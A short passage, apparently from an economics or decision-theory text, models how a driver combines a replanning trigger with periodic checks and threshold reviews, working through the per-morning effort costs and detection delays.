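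An agent can combine a trigger with a limit on how long it goes without planning. A check every 25 mornings would add at most 0.012 a morning to the driver's effort, and any lasting change that a check can reveal would go unnoticed for at most 24 mornings. The driver could also review the threshold every 250 mornings. If each review takes effort worth 3, that adds another 0.012 a morning. The reviews would correct the threshold after a permanent rise in the payoffs, though the driver would have chosen the 250-morning interval without a review. A single week of interviews could easily fall between two reviews, so detecting it would require a signal that responds to the stakes.
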